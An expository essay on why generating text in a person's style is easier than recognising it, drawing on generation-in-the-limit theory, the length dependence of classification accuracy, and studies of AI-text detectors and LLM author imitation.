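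An evaluator could reject every ambiguous text and ask for another. This works well for proofs, because a clearer argument will do just as well as one that is too obscure to check. If the evaluator did this with Anna's messages, only the rhyming ones would be left. They would be easy to label but would poorly represent how Anna writes.

### Generating from a language without identifying it

The same split appears in formal language theory, where a language is a set of strings and no probabilities are involved. In *Language Generation in the Limit*, Kleinberg and Mullainathan (2024) imagine a learner that sees strings from an unknown language one at a time and knows only that the language is on a given list. The learner identifies the language if it eventually settles on the right entry, and generates from it if it eventually produces only new strings that belong to the language.

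"Language Generation in the Limit", by Jon Kleinberg and Sendhil Mullainathan, proves that generation is possible for every list of infinite languages, even an infinite one. Mark Gold and Dana Angluin had already shown that identification is impossible for many such lists, including quite simple ones.

One of their examples has just two languages, one containing all strings and the other only even-length strings. A learner that has seen a million even-length strings still can't rule out an odd-length one coming next. But it can safely generate even-length strings, because those belong to both languages. The learner is in the same position as the model that sends only "On my way" and "Thanks!".

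The comparison is imperfect because a model imitating Anna is told whom to imitate, and this learner is not. The learner also gets an endless supply of examples, while a classifier may get one short message. But the comparison still shows that a generator can always be right even when neither it nor anyone else can identify the language it is using.

This advantage depends on the generator being free to leave out parts of the language. Kleinberg and Mullainathan note that their method may come to draw on an ever narrower part of it. *On the Limits of Language Generation* (2024) shows that if the languages in a list can't be identified, they can't be covered in full by any generator for which one can work out whether it could ever output a given string. If such a generator covered the language exactly, a learner could use it to sort strings into members and non-members, and with examples of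 both it could identify the language after all.

*On Language Generation in the Limit with Bounded Memory* (Kleinberg, Saberi and colleagues, 2026) ranks three tasks by difficulty. Generation is the easiest, generation that covers a fixed fraction of the language is harder, and identification is the hardest. Restricting the learner's memory makes this order clear. A generator that remembers no earlier examples can still succeed on any list of languages, as long as no example keeps recurring forever and the generator may output a set of strings instead of a single one. But with five languages on the list, the most coverage it can guarantee is one sixth of the target language. A learner that remembers only its last guess can fail to identify the right language from a list of three.

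This suggests that "the model writes in the style" can be a weak or a strong claim. It is much easier for a model to write some acceptable tweets in Obama's style than to produce the full range of his tweets.

### One model in both directions

Peyrichou distinguishes several ways in which generation and recognition differ, including how much computation they need. For context-free grammars, which programmers use to define programming languages, the work of generating a string can grow in proportion to its length, while the work of recognising it with the classic method grows with the cube of its length. A string ten times as long then takes ten times as much work to generate and a thousand times as much to recognise.

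Constraints can make generation harder than classification. If a sentence has to express a given meaning and one of its words has k modifiers, a generator may have to build a version for each of the 2^k subsets of modifiers and discard all but one. For ten modifiers, that is 1,024 versions. Faster machines make these differences in computation matter less, whichever task is harder, but they can't identify the style of "On my way" because the text contains too little information.

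Another difference is closer to the problem with styles. In "I saw the man with the telescope", either the speaker or the man may have the telescope. The speaker knows which, but a listener has only the words. Peyrichou describes this with Claude Shannon's theory of communication, in which the receiver is left with some uncertainty about what the sender meant. In the example of Anna and Ben, the classifier starts with one bit of uncertainty, the same as for a coin toss. That uncertainty remains after a shared message but disappears after a distinctive one, so the average after reading is 0.8 bits. The generator has no such uncertainty, because the prompt names the person to imitate.

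Peyrichou gives three reasons why the asymmetry between generating and recognising text persists in language models, even though the same network can both produce a text and calculate its probability. First, training a model requires an enormous amount of analysis, so the work of recognition has only moved to training. Second, a model used as a recogniser gives a probability but no grammatical structure. Third, generating under constraints, such as a required format or factual accuracy, is still harder than generating freely.

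None of these reasons explains why one model would be better at writing a style than at labelling it. The same training serves both tasks, so the resources it takes don't favour either. To label a style, a model needs only the probability of the text under each style, which Bayes' rule turns into a label. It doesn't need the text's grammatical structure. The point about constraints is correct, but constraints make generation harder rather than recognition.

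A better test uses a flawless model that knows the exact probability of every message under both Anna's style and Ben's. It imitates Anna perfectly by sampling from her probabilities, and it classifies messages as well as possible by comparing the two sets of probabilities. It never writes a wrong message, but it labels only 60% of messages correctly. Peyrichou is therefore right that a single model can work in both directions without removing the asymmetry, but the asymmetry remains because, as in the telescope example, the text doesn't preserve everything the writer knew.

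### Measuring from the best possible classifier

The limit on classification accuracy is a property of the texts, not of language models. As Schnell stresses, better algorithms and more training data can bring a classifier closer to the limit but never past it. This is a good reason to measure a model's shortfall from the limit instead of from 100%.

Suppose a model labels 58% of Anna's and Ben's messages correctly, where guessing would get 50% and the best possible classifier would get 60%. The model has gained 8 of the 10 points available above guessing. Another model labels 70% of some longer letters correctly, where the best possible classifier would get 95%, so it has gained 20 of 45 points. The first model makes better use of the available evidence, even though its score is lower.

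By this measure, recognition may even be easier to learn than generation. Davidson and colleagues note that learning a boundary between two classes is generally easier than learning the full distribution of what belongs in each. A model only has to learn that Anna rhymes and Ben uses capitals to label their messages as well as possible, but to imitate Anna faithfully, it must also learn how often she sends each of the ordinary messages. The classifier could therefore reach its limit, a score of 60%, long before the generator reaches its own.

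Nobody knows the limit on how accurately real styles can be labeled. Schnell treats the two sets of probabilities as a thought experiment because no one could estimate them exactly. The limit must be at least as high as the accuracy of any existing classifier. On the Turing-test chats from Hager and colleagues, the detector GPTZero beat Claude Opus 4.6 by more than 11 points, so at least that much of Claude's shortfall is due to Claude rather than the chats. An upper bound is harder to establish, because when every classifier fails on a set of texts, the styles may overlap or the classifiers may all be poor.

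The limit on how well texts can be classified also depends on the collection of texts. *AI Detectors Fail Diverse Student Populations* points out that the usual result for detectors assumes a single, known distribution of human writing and another of machine writing. Real writers vary too much for that assumption to hold. Schnell contrasts two studies. In a 2023 study by Weixin Liang and colleagues, seven detectors wrongly flagged an average of 61.3% of 91 essays by non-native English writers. In work by Jiang and colleagues, detectors separated human from ChatGPT essays almost perfectly on a standardised exam. The studies used different detectors as well as different essays, so the contrast doesn't isolate the effect of the collection, but it does show that accuracy on one set of texts is a poor guide to accuracy on another.

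A model's imitations can also be easier or harder to label than the original messages. If a model imitated Anna only in rhymes and Ben only in capitals, the highest possible labeling accuracy would rise from 60% to 100%. If it imitated them using only messages that both of them send, that limit would fall to 50%, even though the person being imitated might have sent any of those messages.

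## How recognition improves with length

A classifier can be at most 60% accurate at telling whether Anna or Ben wrote a single message, but a longer sample allows much higher accuracy. Ten messages from the same person will usually include a rhyme or a line in capitals, which identifies the writer. All ten are stock messages only 11% of the time, and a guess is right in half of those cases, so the best possible accuracy is about 95%.

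Most writers use the same common words at slightly different rates, so each word usually makes only a small difference to the odds that a particular writer wrote the text, and a classifier has to add up many of these differences.

### How evidence adds up

For two styles A and B and a text of n words,

log [P(text | A) / P(text | B)] = Σ log [P(wᵢ | A) / P(wᵢ | B)],

where wᵢ is the i-th word and each probability takes the preceding words into account. The left side is the logarithm of the likelihood ratio. If the styles are equally common, a positive total favours A and a negative one favours B.

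When a text is in style A, the terms are positive on average, so the expected total grows in proportion to n. The total also varies by chance between texts, but if the words are independent, this spread grows only with the square root of n, because words that point towards A partly cancel words that point towards B. Quadrupling the length of a text therefore only doubles the expected total relative to the spread.

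Suppose "that" makes up 2% of the words in style A and 1% in style B, and the styles are otherwise identical and equally common. Suppose also that words are independent. Each "that" then doubles the odds in favour of A, and every other word lowers them by about 1%. Roughly three quarters of 20-word texts contain no "that", and the probability that such a text is in style B is only 55%. If a 20-word text contains exactly one "that", the probability of style A is 62%. The table shows how well the best possible classifier does at three lengths.

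| Words | Average count of "that" in A and B | Standard deviation in A and B | Label as A if the count is at least | Best possible accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0.4 and 0.2 | 0.6 and 0.4 | 1 | 58% |
| 200 | 4 and 2 | 2.0 and 1.4 | 3 | 72% |
| 1,000 | 20 and 10 | 4.4 and 3.1 | 15 | 91% |

The difference between the two averages is much smaller than the chance variation at 20 words, but more than twice as large as that variation at 1,000 words. Each additional word helps less, though. Starting from the 50% accuracy of a coin toss, each of the first 20 words adds almost 0.4 percentage points, while each of the last 800 adds about 0.02.

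Accuracy can reach 60% with one message from Anna or Ben, and almost the same, 58%, with 20 words in this example. With ten times as much text, it can reach 95% for Anna and Ben but only 72% in this example. We therefore can't tell from a score on short texts how quickly recognition will improve on longer ones.

Wu, Cheung and colleagues (2026), in *Hidden Human-Like Nature of Machine-Generated Texts*, derive how many sentences the best possible AI-text detector needs. If sentences are independent, the number grows in proportion to

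ln [1 / (1 − AUC)] / [(1 − h)² δ²].

AUC is the chance that the detector ranks a random machine text above a random human one, so guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect detector scores 1. δ is the total variation distance between human and machine sentences, and h is the share of sentences in a machine text that could just as well be human, such as "Thank you for your letter". If half the sentences are like that, the text has to be four times as long to reach the same AUC as a text with none. Raising the AUC from 0.9 to 0.99 doubles the length needed. The formula also has terms for sentences that depend on one another, because a sentence that continues the previous one adds less new evidence.

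The length needed for recognition grows as 1/δ² when the evidence consists of many weak hints, as in the example with "that". It grows more slowly when some sentences are conclusive. A reader of Anna's messages needs to find only one rhyme, and the amount of text this takes grows as 1/δ.

### How long a text has to be

Many AI-text detectors give each token a score and flag a text if the average is above a cut-off. For these detectors, *How Short Is Too Short?* gives the minimum number of tokens as

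n* = (1/ρ) × [(z₁₋α σ₀ + z₁₋β σ₁) / (μ₁ − μ₀)]².

- μ₀ and μ₁ are the average scores per token in human and machine text.
- σ₀ and σ₁ are the standard deviations of those scores.
- α is the false-positive rate that the user will accept, and 1 − β is the true-positive rate that the user wants.
- z₁₋α and z₁₋β come from the normal distribution. For 5% false positives and 80% true positives, they are 1.64 and 0.84.
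- ρ, between 0 and 1, allows for dependence between tokens. If ρ is 0.5, 200 tokens carry as much evidence as 100 independent ones.

To keep the false positive rate at α, the cut-off has to be z₁₋α standard errors above the average human score. To catch a share 1 − β of machine texts, the average machine score has to be z₁₋β standard errors above the cut-off. The standard error is σ/√(ρn), so it shrinks as the text gets longer. The formula gives the length at which the gap between the two averages equals the sum of these two distances.

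We can apply it to the earlier example by giving each "that" a score of 1 and every other word 0. We then need texts of about 790 words to catch 80% of those in style A while wrongly accepting 5% of those in style B. If "that" made up 1.5% of style A instead of 2%, halving the difference between the styles, we would need about 2,800 words, almost four times as many.

The researchers then tested three real detectors. Log-likelihood averages how probable each token is according to GPT-2, a small language model from 2019. Log-rank uses each token's position in GPT-2's ranked predictions. Binoculars compares how improbable the text is under one model with how improbable that model's predictions are under a closely related one. The human texts were Wikipedia articles, news stories and Amazon reviews, and two small open models, Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B, wrote passages on the same topics. The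 researchers cut every text to its first 10 to 200 tokens and set a separate threshold for each length so that about 5% of human texts would be wrongly flagged. The table shows the share of machine texts that each detector caught.

| Tokens | Log-likelihood | Log-rank | Binoculars |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 3.7% | 2.9% | 10.5% |
| 20 | 5.1% | 4.6% | 13.0% |
| 30 | 9.7% | 7.4% | 15.7% |
| 50 | 9.7% | 9.4% | 21.6% |
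| 100 | 20.8% | 21.1% | 29.3% |
| 200 | 36.3% | 37.0% | 59.1% |

At 10 tokens, log-likelihood and log-rank flagged machine texts no more often than human ones. All three detectors improved steadily as the texts got longer. The last increase for Binoculars is partly due to a change in the mix of sources. Very few of the news stories were 200 tokens long, so the longest texts were nearly all from Wikipedia and Amazon. If the three sources had counted equally, Binoculars would have caught about 54% of the machine texts at that length.

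Based on the averages and spreads of log-likelihood scores at 200 tokens, the formula predicts that the detector would need about 1,100 tokens to catch 80% of machine texts. Based on those at 10 tokens, it predicts about 6,000. The predictions differ because the formula assumes that the averages and spreads are the same at every length, but they change. The average score of human texts rose from −5.48 at 10 tokens to −3.46 at 200, presumably because GPT-2 has little context for predicting a text's first words. The researchers tested nothing longer than 200 tokens, so even the lower figure is a rough extrapolation.

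### Why a cut-off for long texts fails on short ones

Someone who tosses a fair coin ten times will get at least 60% heads more than a third of the time. With 200 tosses, the chance is about three in a thousand. A detector's average score behaves the same way. A human text of 10 tokens often has a very high average by chance, while one of 200 tokens seldom does.

A cut-off that gives a false-positive rate of α at n₀ tokens will therefore give a different rate at n tokens:

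1 − Φ(z₁₋α √(n/n₀)),

where Φ(z) is the share of a normal distribution below z. For a cut-off with 1% false positives, the rate rises to 5% at half the original length and 12% at a quarter of it.

The researchers set the cut-off for Binoculars so that it wrongly flagged 5% of human texts at 200 tokens. With the same cut-off, it wrongly flagged 29.4% at 10 tokens, compared with the 36% the formula predicts. The formula is less accurate at 100 tokens, where it predicts 12% and the actual rate was 19.1%. The 200-token texts lacked news stories, so the researchers set the cut-off on a different mix of texts from the one they applied it to, which may explain some of that error.

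Log-likelihood erred in the opposite direction. Its cut-off for 200-token texts flagged only 1.0% of 10-token human texts. Scores vary more among short human texts, but they are also much lower on average, so most fall well below the cut-off. Short machine texts score lower too, so the detector misses more of them.

A study that uses one cut-off for all lengths therefore mixes two effects. Short texts contain less evidence, and the cut-off is also in the wrong place for them. Setting a cut-off for each length, as in the table above, removes only the second effect.

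### Short texts that classifiers label well

Other classifiers do far better on texts this short. In *Looking for the Inner Music*, Hicke and Mimno (2025) trained two language models, Llama-3 8B and Flan-T5 XL, to identify the author of sentences of 20 to 50 words from 81 English novels by 27 authors. They also trained the models to classify sentences from another 30 novels as fantasy, historical fiction, horror, mystery or science fiction. Both models identified the right author more than 50% of the time, compared with 4% by chance, and the right genre more than 70% of the time, compared with 20% by chance.

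Part of this success came from overlap between the training and test books. Two thirds of the sentences in the author test were from novels that had also supplied training sentences. On novels left out of training, the models still identified the author from one sentence roughly 24% of the time (about 6.5 times the guessing rate) and the genre roughly 50% of the time (about 2.5 times the guessing rate).

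Llama had also memorised some of the novels before Hicke and Mimno trained it. When they simply asked it who wrote each sentence, it was right 33% of the time overall and 88% of the time for Charles Dickens. It tended to do best on famous authors. Flan-T5 got only one sentence right in the author test, so its later success can't have come from recalling the books in this way.

Training also changed which authors Llama could recognise. Its accuracy fell from 88% to 44% on Dickens and rose from 1% to 62% on the less famous Marie Corelli. The sentences were the same length as before, so these changes came entirely from the model.

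Hicke and Mimno then altered the sentences to see which clues mattered. When they shuffled the words, Flan-T5 did worse than a simple classifier that only counts words, so Flan-T5 had relied heavily on word order. Hiding common words such as "the" and "of" hurt both models, but hiding the same number of random words hurt them at least as much. A real sentence therefore contains many clues, unlike the example in which only the rate of "that" differed.

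Quaremba, Yan and colleagues (2026) had good results with even shorter texts in *Linear Probing Provides Robust and Efficient Detection of Machine-Generated Text*. They trained two linear probes, which are simple classifiers that work on a language model's internal activations, to detect machine-written scientific abstracts. They also trained RoBERTa, a small language model similar to BERT, on the same task. They trained each classifier separately for each text length. The AUCs were between 0.84 and 0.87 at 25 characters (about four words), between 0.91 and 0.97 at 100 characters, and at least 0.99 at 200.

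If the scores of human and machine texts follow normal distributions with equal spreads, an AUC of 0.85 corresponds to catching only about 43% of machine texts at a 5% false-positive rate. On the same assumption, the results for Binoculars correspond to AUCs of about 0.61 at 10 tokens and 0.91 at 200. The trained classifiers therefore separated human and machine texts almost as well with four words as Binoculars did with 200 tokens.

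The classifiers had an easier task, however, because their training and test texts came from the same set of abstracts. At full length, all three separated human from machine abstracts perfectly. When Quaremba and colleagues trained RoBERTa on other kinds of text instead, its AUC on full-length abstracts fell from 1.00 to 0.91. They did not repeat that test on short texts, where the drop could be larger.

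Jabarian and Imas (2025), in *Artificial Writing and Automated Detection*, tested three commercial detectors on 1,992 human passages and the same number from each of four language models. The passages ranged from Amazon reviews of about 80 words to novel extracts of almost 1,000 words. Pangram, the best detector, had an AUC of at least 0.998 for every genre and model. GPTZero had a perfect AUC on résumés, which averaged about 800 words, but its AUC on reviews was between 0.96 and 0.99.

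Jabarian and Imas also looked separately at passages of under 50 words. They left out the third detector, OriginalityAI, because it rejected some of these passages as too short. Pangram's AUC was between 0.96 and 1, and GPTZero's was between 0.78 and 1. Both of the lowest AUCs come from news passages by Claude Opus 4, and the error rates imply that there were only nine of these. Outside news, the lowest AUCs were 0.99 for Pangram and 0.88 for GPTZero.

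Length made little difference to Pangram but more to GPTZero. In genres other than news, GPTZero missed 13% to 20% of Gemini 2.0 Flash's passages under 50 words, depending on genre, but only about 5% to 7% of the model's passages of all lengths.

The machine texts in this study were also fairly easy to spot. The prompt gave the models a topic and a length and asked them to be "clear and human-like", but it didn't ask them to imitate a particular writer's style. GPT-4.1's Amazon reviews needed 13 years of schooling to read, according to a standard readability formula, compared with 7 for the human reviews. One of Claude Sonnet 4's short texts, meant as the counterpart of a flippant blog post, was a polite refusal to make jokes about people with dwarfism. Most readers would probably be able to tell those two apart in fewer than 50 words.

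### What "too short" depends on

No single minimum length applies to all recognition tasks, partly because some classes are much easier to tell apart than others. In the tests behind *How Short Is Too Short?*, log-likelihood detected 15.8% of Llama's texts at 50 tokens but only 11.5% of Mistral's at 200. The human texts and cut-offs were the same for both models, so the choice of model mattered more than a fourfold difference in length. Similarly, RoBERTa's AUC was 0.87 on 25 characters of a scientific abstract but only 0.75 on Wikipedia paragraphs that a person began and a language model continued.

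In *Limits of LLM Text Detectors in Education*, Gehring and Paaßen (2025) kept the length at about 300 words but changed how they defined the two classes. RoBERTa separated essays by students from essays by a language model almost perfectly, with an AUC of 0.998. Under a more realistic rule, students could have a language model correct or rewrite their own essays, but not write new ones. RoBERTa's AUC then fell to 0.77, because many of the permitted essays contained a language model's wording.

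Under this second rule, they cut the essays to at most 250, 200, 150, 100 and 50 words. This tests the effect of length better than comparing Turing-test chats, which interrogators could end early. All four detectors got worse as the essays got shorter. Ghostbuster, which combines word probabilities from several simple models, declined most, and its scores were already considerably lower once essays fell below 250 words. RoBERTa declined least, but it had the lowest AUC on the full essays, so its score had less room to fall. It did best of the four on essays under 50 words but still performed poorly.

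More text doesn't help a detector that relies on the wrong features. Jabarian and Imas tested an old detector that OpenAI had trained to recognise GPT-2. Its AUC was between 0.63 and 0.78 on Amazon reviews, but only between 0.40 and 0.53 on résumés, which were ten times as long. The extra length didn't help, apparently because newer models' résumés don't resemble GPT-2's writing.

Training on short texts can make a large difference. *EnsemJudge* (Wang, Ren and colleagues, 2026) tested detectors on Chinese texts of 64 to 512 characters. The topics and language models behind these texts were absent from the training data. The measure, macro F1, accounts for both missed machine texts and false alarms. It is 1 for a perfect classifier and 0.33 for one that gives every text the same label.

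| Detector | 64 characters | 128 | 256 | 512 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5, ordinary training | 0.45 | 0.84 | 0.99 | 1.00 |
| Qwen2.5, trained on short texts | 0.95 | 0.97 | 0.98 | 0.99 |
| GLM-4, ordinary training | 0.34 | 0.61 | 0.94 | 1.00 |
| Binoculars | 0.84 | 0.89 | 0.94 | 0.98 |

Qwen2.5 did poorly on 64-character texts with ordinary training, but it scored 0.95 after training on texts of 110 to 150 words, so the short texts contained enough evidence. GLM-4's score of 0.34 is almost what it would get by giving every text the same label, so its problem on short texts seems to have been a strong bias towards one answer rather than a lack of evidence.

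Even at 64 characters, a version of Qwen2.5 trained on texts of 55 to 75 words scored 0.92, better than the version trained on the very shortest texts. But both versions did slightly worse than the ordinary one at 512 characters.

Binoculars needed no training on labelled texts, although Wang and colleagues set its cut-offs by text length. Its score of 0.84 at 64 characters is much better than its results on English texts of 50 tokens, where its accuracy was equivalent to about 67% at best. The two tests used different languages, machine writers and models inside Binoculars, so even a single detector has no fixed minimum text length.

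A low score on short texts is therefore weak evidence that the texts can't be classified. The evidence is stronger if classifiers trained on texts of that length, with suitable cut-offs, also fail.

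## How imitation succeeds and fails as texts grow

A longer text gives a classifier more evidence and an imitator more chances to make a mistake. A model writing a one-sentence tweet as Obama has to get only that sentence right, but in a whole speech, one phrase that he would never use can reveal the imitation.

Suppose each sentence independently has a 2% chance of containing a slip like that. A text of k sentences then has no slips with probability 0.98ᵏ. The table compares this probability with the best possible recognition in the earlier example, where two styles differ only in how often they use "that". It assumes 20 words per sentence.

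| Words | Sentences | Imitations without a slip | Best possible recognition |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 1 | 98% | 58% |
| 200 | 10 | 82% | 72% |
| 280 | 14 | 75% | 75% |
| 1,000 | 50 | 36% | 91% |

The curves cross a little short of 300 words, the pattern the short-text hypothesis predicts. But the numbers are only illustrative, and small changes to them move the crossing a long way. It falls at about 150 words with a slip rate of 5%, and at a little over 400 with a rate of 1%. The two scores are also on different scales, because a classifier that guesses is right half the time, while the share of clean texts can fall to zero. If we express recognition as a share of the possible gain over guessing, it doesn't overtake imitation until about 450 words.

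Slips are also unlikely to be independent, because a model that has misunderstood a style will probably get it wrong repeatedly. Suppose one text in ten has a 20% chance of a slip in every sentence, and the other nine have none. The average is still 2% per sentence, but 90% of fifty-sentence texts have no slips, compared with 36% if slips were independent.

Length is a disadvantage only to an imitator that makes mistakes. If a model imitated Obama perfectly, a classifier would attribute its long texts to him more often than its short ones, just as it would with texts he wrote himself.

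### News, emails, forum posts and blogs

*Catch Me If You Can?* tested how well six models imitate the writing of 400 people in news articles, work emails, Reddit posts, and blogs. Each model received five samples of a person's writing and a summary of another text by the same person, then wrote its own version of that text.

The researchers measured fidelity in four ways. One classifier picked the five most likely authors, and an imitation passed if the target was among them. A second predicted whether the imitation and the original text had the same author. The researchers also measured how far each imitation was from the target's usual style, using a statistical profile of that person's vocabulary and syntax. Finally, GPTZero classified each text as human-written or machine-written.

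Imitations of news articles and emails scored highest on the two authorship classifiers, and imitations of Reddit posts and blogs scored lowest. Some of this is due to subject matter. Journalists tend to cover their own topics, so an article on the right topic points to the right journalist whatever its style. To check this, the researchers gave four of the models the summary without any writing samples. The table shows how often the target author was among the top five for Gemini 2.0 Flash. In the last column, the floor is the score without samples and the ceiling is the score of the person's real texts.

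| Kind of writing | No samples | Five samples | Real texts | Share of possible gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| News articles | 88% | 92% | 95% | 62% |
| Emails | 29% | 60% | 80% | 60% |
| Blogs | 20% | 44% | 96% | 33% |
| Reddit posts | 19% | 36% | 90% | 23% |

The 92% for news therefore mostly reflects topic. The 62% in the last column is also unreliable, because the floor and ceiling are only seven points apart, and the same calculation gives 17% for GPT-4o-mini and 81% for Gemma 3. The figure for emails is steadier, between 55% and 67% for all four models, so models seem to pick up more of a person's style in emails than in blogs or forum posts.

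The verification classifier gave the opposite order for the two informal kinds, accepting 66% of Gemini's Reddit posts but only 21% of its blog posts. GPTZero labelled 54% of Gemini's emails as human, but only about 20% of its other texts. For GPT-4o, the figures were 17% for emails and below 1% for everything else.

Length doesn't explain these differences. The news articles were almost twice as long on average as the other texts, yet models imitated them best. Emails, Reddit posts and blogs had similar average lengths but very different scores.

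The researchers also tried choosing the five samples closest in length to the target text. Attribution scores changed by about two points at most, and verification scores rose by two points or less. But by the statistical profile, imitations matched the right person less often in all four kinds of writing, with the score for Reddit posts falling from 72% to 57%. The researchers suggest that samples of similar length show less of the variety in a person's style. This experiment varied the length of the samples, not the imitations, so it doesn't show whether long imitations fail more often. Changing the number of samples between two and ten made little difference.

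### Impersonation in forensic tests

Email imitation did much worse in a forensic test. In *Authorship Impersonation via LLM Prompting does not Evade Authorship Verification Methods*, Zeng and Nini (2026) had GPT-4o impersonate people in emails, text messages and tweets. They then applied six verification methods, including some that forensic linguists could use on disputed texts. Each method gives a log-likelihood ratio, with positive values favouring the claimed author.

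Nearly all the ratios were negative. The methods rejected the tweets most strongly and the emails least. Elaborate prompts, including one that had the model draft several plans and vote on them, did no better overall than a single sentence of instructions.

Both studies used emails from employees of the energy company Enron. The verification classifier in *Catch Me If You Can?* accepted about 96% of the imitated emails, while Zeng and Nini's methods rejected most of theirs. Content probably accounts for much of the difference. In the first study, the model worked from a summary of the same email that the classifier used for comparison, and the classifier accepted about 85% of emails even when the model had seen no writing samples. Zeng and Nini had GPT-4o rewrite a text by somebody else, so a match in topic could not help the imitations pass. However, all their impersonations in a genre started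 from one source text, so an unusual source could make a whole genre look harder to imitate.

The firm rejection of tweets is weaker evidence against the short-text hypothesis than it looks, because Zeng and Nini joined each person's tweets into samples of about 500 tokens to match the other genres. A model could write one convincing tweet and still fail when a few dozen are judged together.

Some of the methods rejected GPT-4o's impersonations more reliably than they rejected real texts by other people. For one neural method, the rejection rate on emails was 69% higher than usual. Zeng and Nini link this to vocabulary. People repeat their favourite words and phrases, and GPT-4o's texts had less of this repetition than the target's own writing.

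### Poems and tweets

Alsadhan had the same three models write tweets in the style of Trump and Obama and poems in the style of Walt Whitman and William Wordsworth. The poems averaged about 200 tokens, more than ten times the length of the tweets.

The difference in length had little effect on how well classifiers separated imitations from originals. Averaged over both writers and all three models, BERT was 95% accurate on poems and 96% on tweets. A simpler classifier with eight features, such as perplexity, emotional tone and reading level, was 94% accurate on poems and 91% on tweets. That classifier did worst on GPT-4o's imitations of Obama, at 84%.

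The classifiers had an advantage on the tweets, because they had 6,000 tweets for each pairing of a writer and a model but only 600 poems. With equal amounts of data, BERT might well have done better on the poems. Topic may also have helped the classifiers with the tweets, since the models wrote only about economics and healthcare.

Judged by perplexity, the longer texts were the better imitations. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's imitations of Whitman had a median perplexity of 83, against 82 for the real poems, and its imitations of Wordsworth had the same median as the real poems, 111. The imitated tweets had lower perplexity than the real ones, meaning they were more predictable. Yet BERT identified Claude's poems more easily than the other two models' poems, so matching the poets' perplexity did not make them hard to detect.

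The short texts failed more clearly when taken together. Trump's 3,000 real tweets contain about 5,000 different words, while Gemini's 3,000 imitations contain only about 600. The restriction to two topics explains part of this, but a reader who saw fifty of the imitations in a row would probably notice the repetition even if each one seemed plausible. Zeng and Nini's finding that GPT-4o varies its words more than people do is compatible with this result, because a model can avoid repeating itself within a text and still write much the same text each time.

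### One-line posts

Imitating the way people write on a website is easier than imitating one person, because many more texts count as successes. *Investigating Wit, Creativity, and Detectability of Large Language Models* (Buz, Frost and colleagues, 2024) studied "shower thoughts", witty one-line observations that people post on Reddit, which average 81 characters. Three older models, GPT-2, GPT-Neo and the GPT-3.5 version of ChatGPT, wrote imitations.

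Fifty-six people rated real and generated posts and said whether they thought a person had written each one. They correctly identified 73% of GPT-2's posts as generated, but only 48% of GPT-Neo's and 46% of ChatGPT's. They also recognised 64% of the real posts as human. Weighting real and generated posts equally, they were right 56% of the time for GPT-Neo and 55% for ChatGPT, which is slightly better than guessing. The paper describes the 48% and 46% as worse than guessing, but those figures leave out the real posts.

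Classifiers that Buz and colleagues trained on such posts were 90% to 95% accurate when each handled one model's posts, and 87% accurate with all three models together. A single line therefore contained enough evidence to identify most of the imitations, although the readers missed it. The generated posts were again less varied as a collection. A sample of 5,000 real posts used about 13,000 different words, while 5,000 ChatGPT posts used 7,200.

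Dawkins, Fraser and Kiritchenko (2025), in *When Detection Fails*, found a much wider range of results at tweet length. They compared human tweets on eleven controversial topics with tweets by several models, some adapted to how people write on the platform. A classifier trained on examples from the same source could identify tweets by ordinary GPT-4o with 99.9% accuracy, and tweets by the most human-like version of GPT-4o with 71.6% accuracy.

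Ordinary GPT-4o's tweets were recognizable by their length and their many emojis and hashtags. The adapted version's tweets were close to human ones in length, emoji use and nearly all the grammatical features that the researchers measured. Human readers were 61% accurate at telling the ordinary version's tweets from human ones, and 54% accurate with the adapted version's.

Both sets of tweets were short, so their length can't explain the 28-point difference in the classifier's accuracy. A tweet with more than enough evidence to reveal a poor imitation can have far too little to reveal a good one. Even the good imitation was imperfect, since an accuracy of 71.6% implies a total variation distance of at least 0.43 between the two sets of tweets.

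### Continuing someone else's essay

Models have earned near-perfect scores for imitating another person's style over several hundred words, which suggests that not every extra sentence is a serious risk. In *How Well Do LLMs Imitate Human Writing Style?*, Jemama and Kumar (2025) gave five open models the first half of an academic essay and asked for a continuation of about the same length. The essays averaged 1,561 words, so a typical continuation would be close to 800. A verifier then decided whether the continuation matched the original author's style.

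Three of the five models passed at least 99.9% of the time, and the other two passed 99% and 96.9%. The prompt affected the pass rate far more than the choice of model did.

| What the model received | Pass rate across five models |
|---|---|
| Statistics about the author's style | 3% to 7% |
| One paragraph by the author | 68% to 95% |
| Two paragraphs by the author | 91% to 100% |
| The first half of the essay | 97% to 100% |

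The verifier measures the average resemblance between two texts, so a few odd sentences in a long continuation barely affect the result. If a single slip were enough to fail, a 99.9% pass rate at 800 words, or 40 sentences of 20 words each, would require a slip rate of about one in 40,000 sentences. The models were surely not that accurate. The single-slip standard better suits a reader who knows the author well and notices one wrong phrase.

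Shared subject matter probably raised the scores as well, since a continuation has to stay on the essay's subject. The verifier compares short sequences of characters, which reflect topic words as well as habits of spelling and punctuation, and a numerical summary of each text's meaning. Jemama and Kumar calibrated it on the first and last 500 words of essays, so two passages by one author would normally share a subject there too. They did not include a model that continues the essay in its own ordinary style, which would show the pass rate to expect without imitation.

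But when the models received one or two paragraphs, they were instructed to write about a different topic. They still passed at least two thirds of the time, so topic alone is unlikely to explain their success.

The generated essays also remained much more predictable than the human ones. Their average perplexity, measured with GPT-2, was 15.2 (16.07 elsewhere in the paper), against 29.5 for human essays. This means that GPT-2's predictions of the next token were, on average, as uncertain as a choice among about 15 equally likely tokens for the generated essays and about 30 for the human ones.

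A text can match an author's style by the verifier's standard and still be too predictable, because style verification and predictability measure different properties. For example, a model can copy an author's long sentences, semicolons between clauses and frequent opening "However", but still choose the most obvious noun or verb each time. It might write "the committee met; nothing changed" where the author would have written "the committee dithered; nothing thawed", which has the same punctuation and structure but less predictable words.

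Jemama and Kumar's breakdown of perplexity by prompt leaves out the continuations, so the 99.9% and the 15.2 may not come from exactly the same essays. But the figures are similar in the two-paragraph condition, where the model Llama 4 Scout passed 98.8% of the time with an average perplexity of 15.16.

A perfect imitation would also have to be as unpredictable as the author's writing. About 90% of the generated essays had a perplexity of 20 or less, compared with 15% of the human essays. The total variation distance between the two sets of essays is therefore at least 0.75, however well each generated essay scores on the verifier.

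### When the imitation is partly a copy

A model with access to a person's writing can also copy from it. *Explicit Style Extraction for Personalized Long-Form Text Generation* (2026) warns that generated text can repeat sentences from a user's earlier documents. A copied sentence is already in the user's style, so copying raises a style fidelity score without any skill at imitation.

Gemini 3 Pro got the best score in Gupta and Ishihara's test on Amazon reviewers, probably helped by copying heavily from the samples. Most of the other models struggled, even though the samples were about 700 words long and the researchers had picked 100 reviewers for their very consistent styles.

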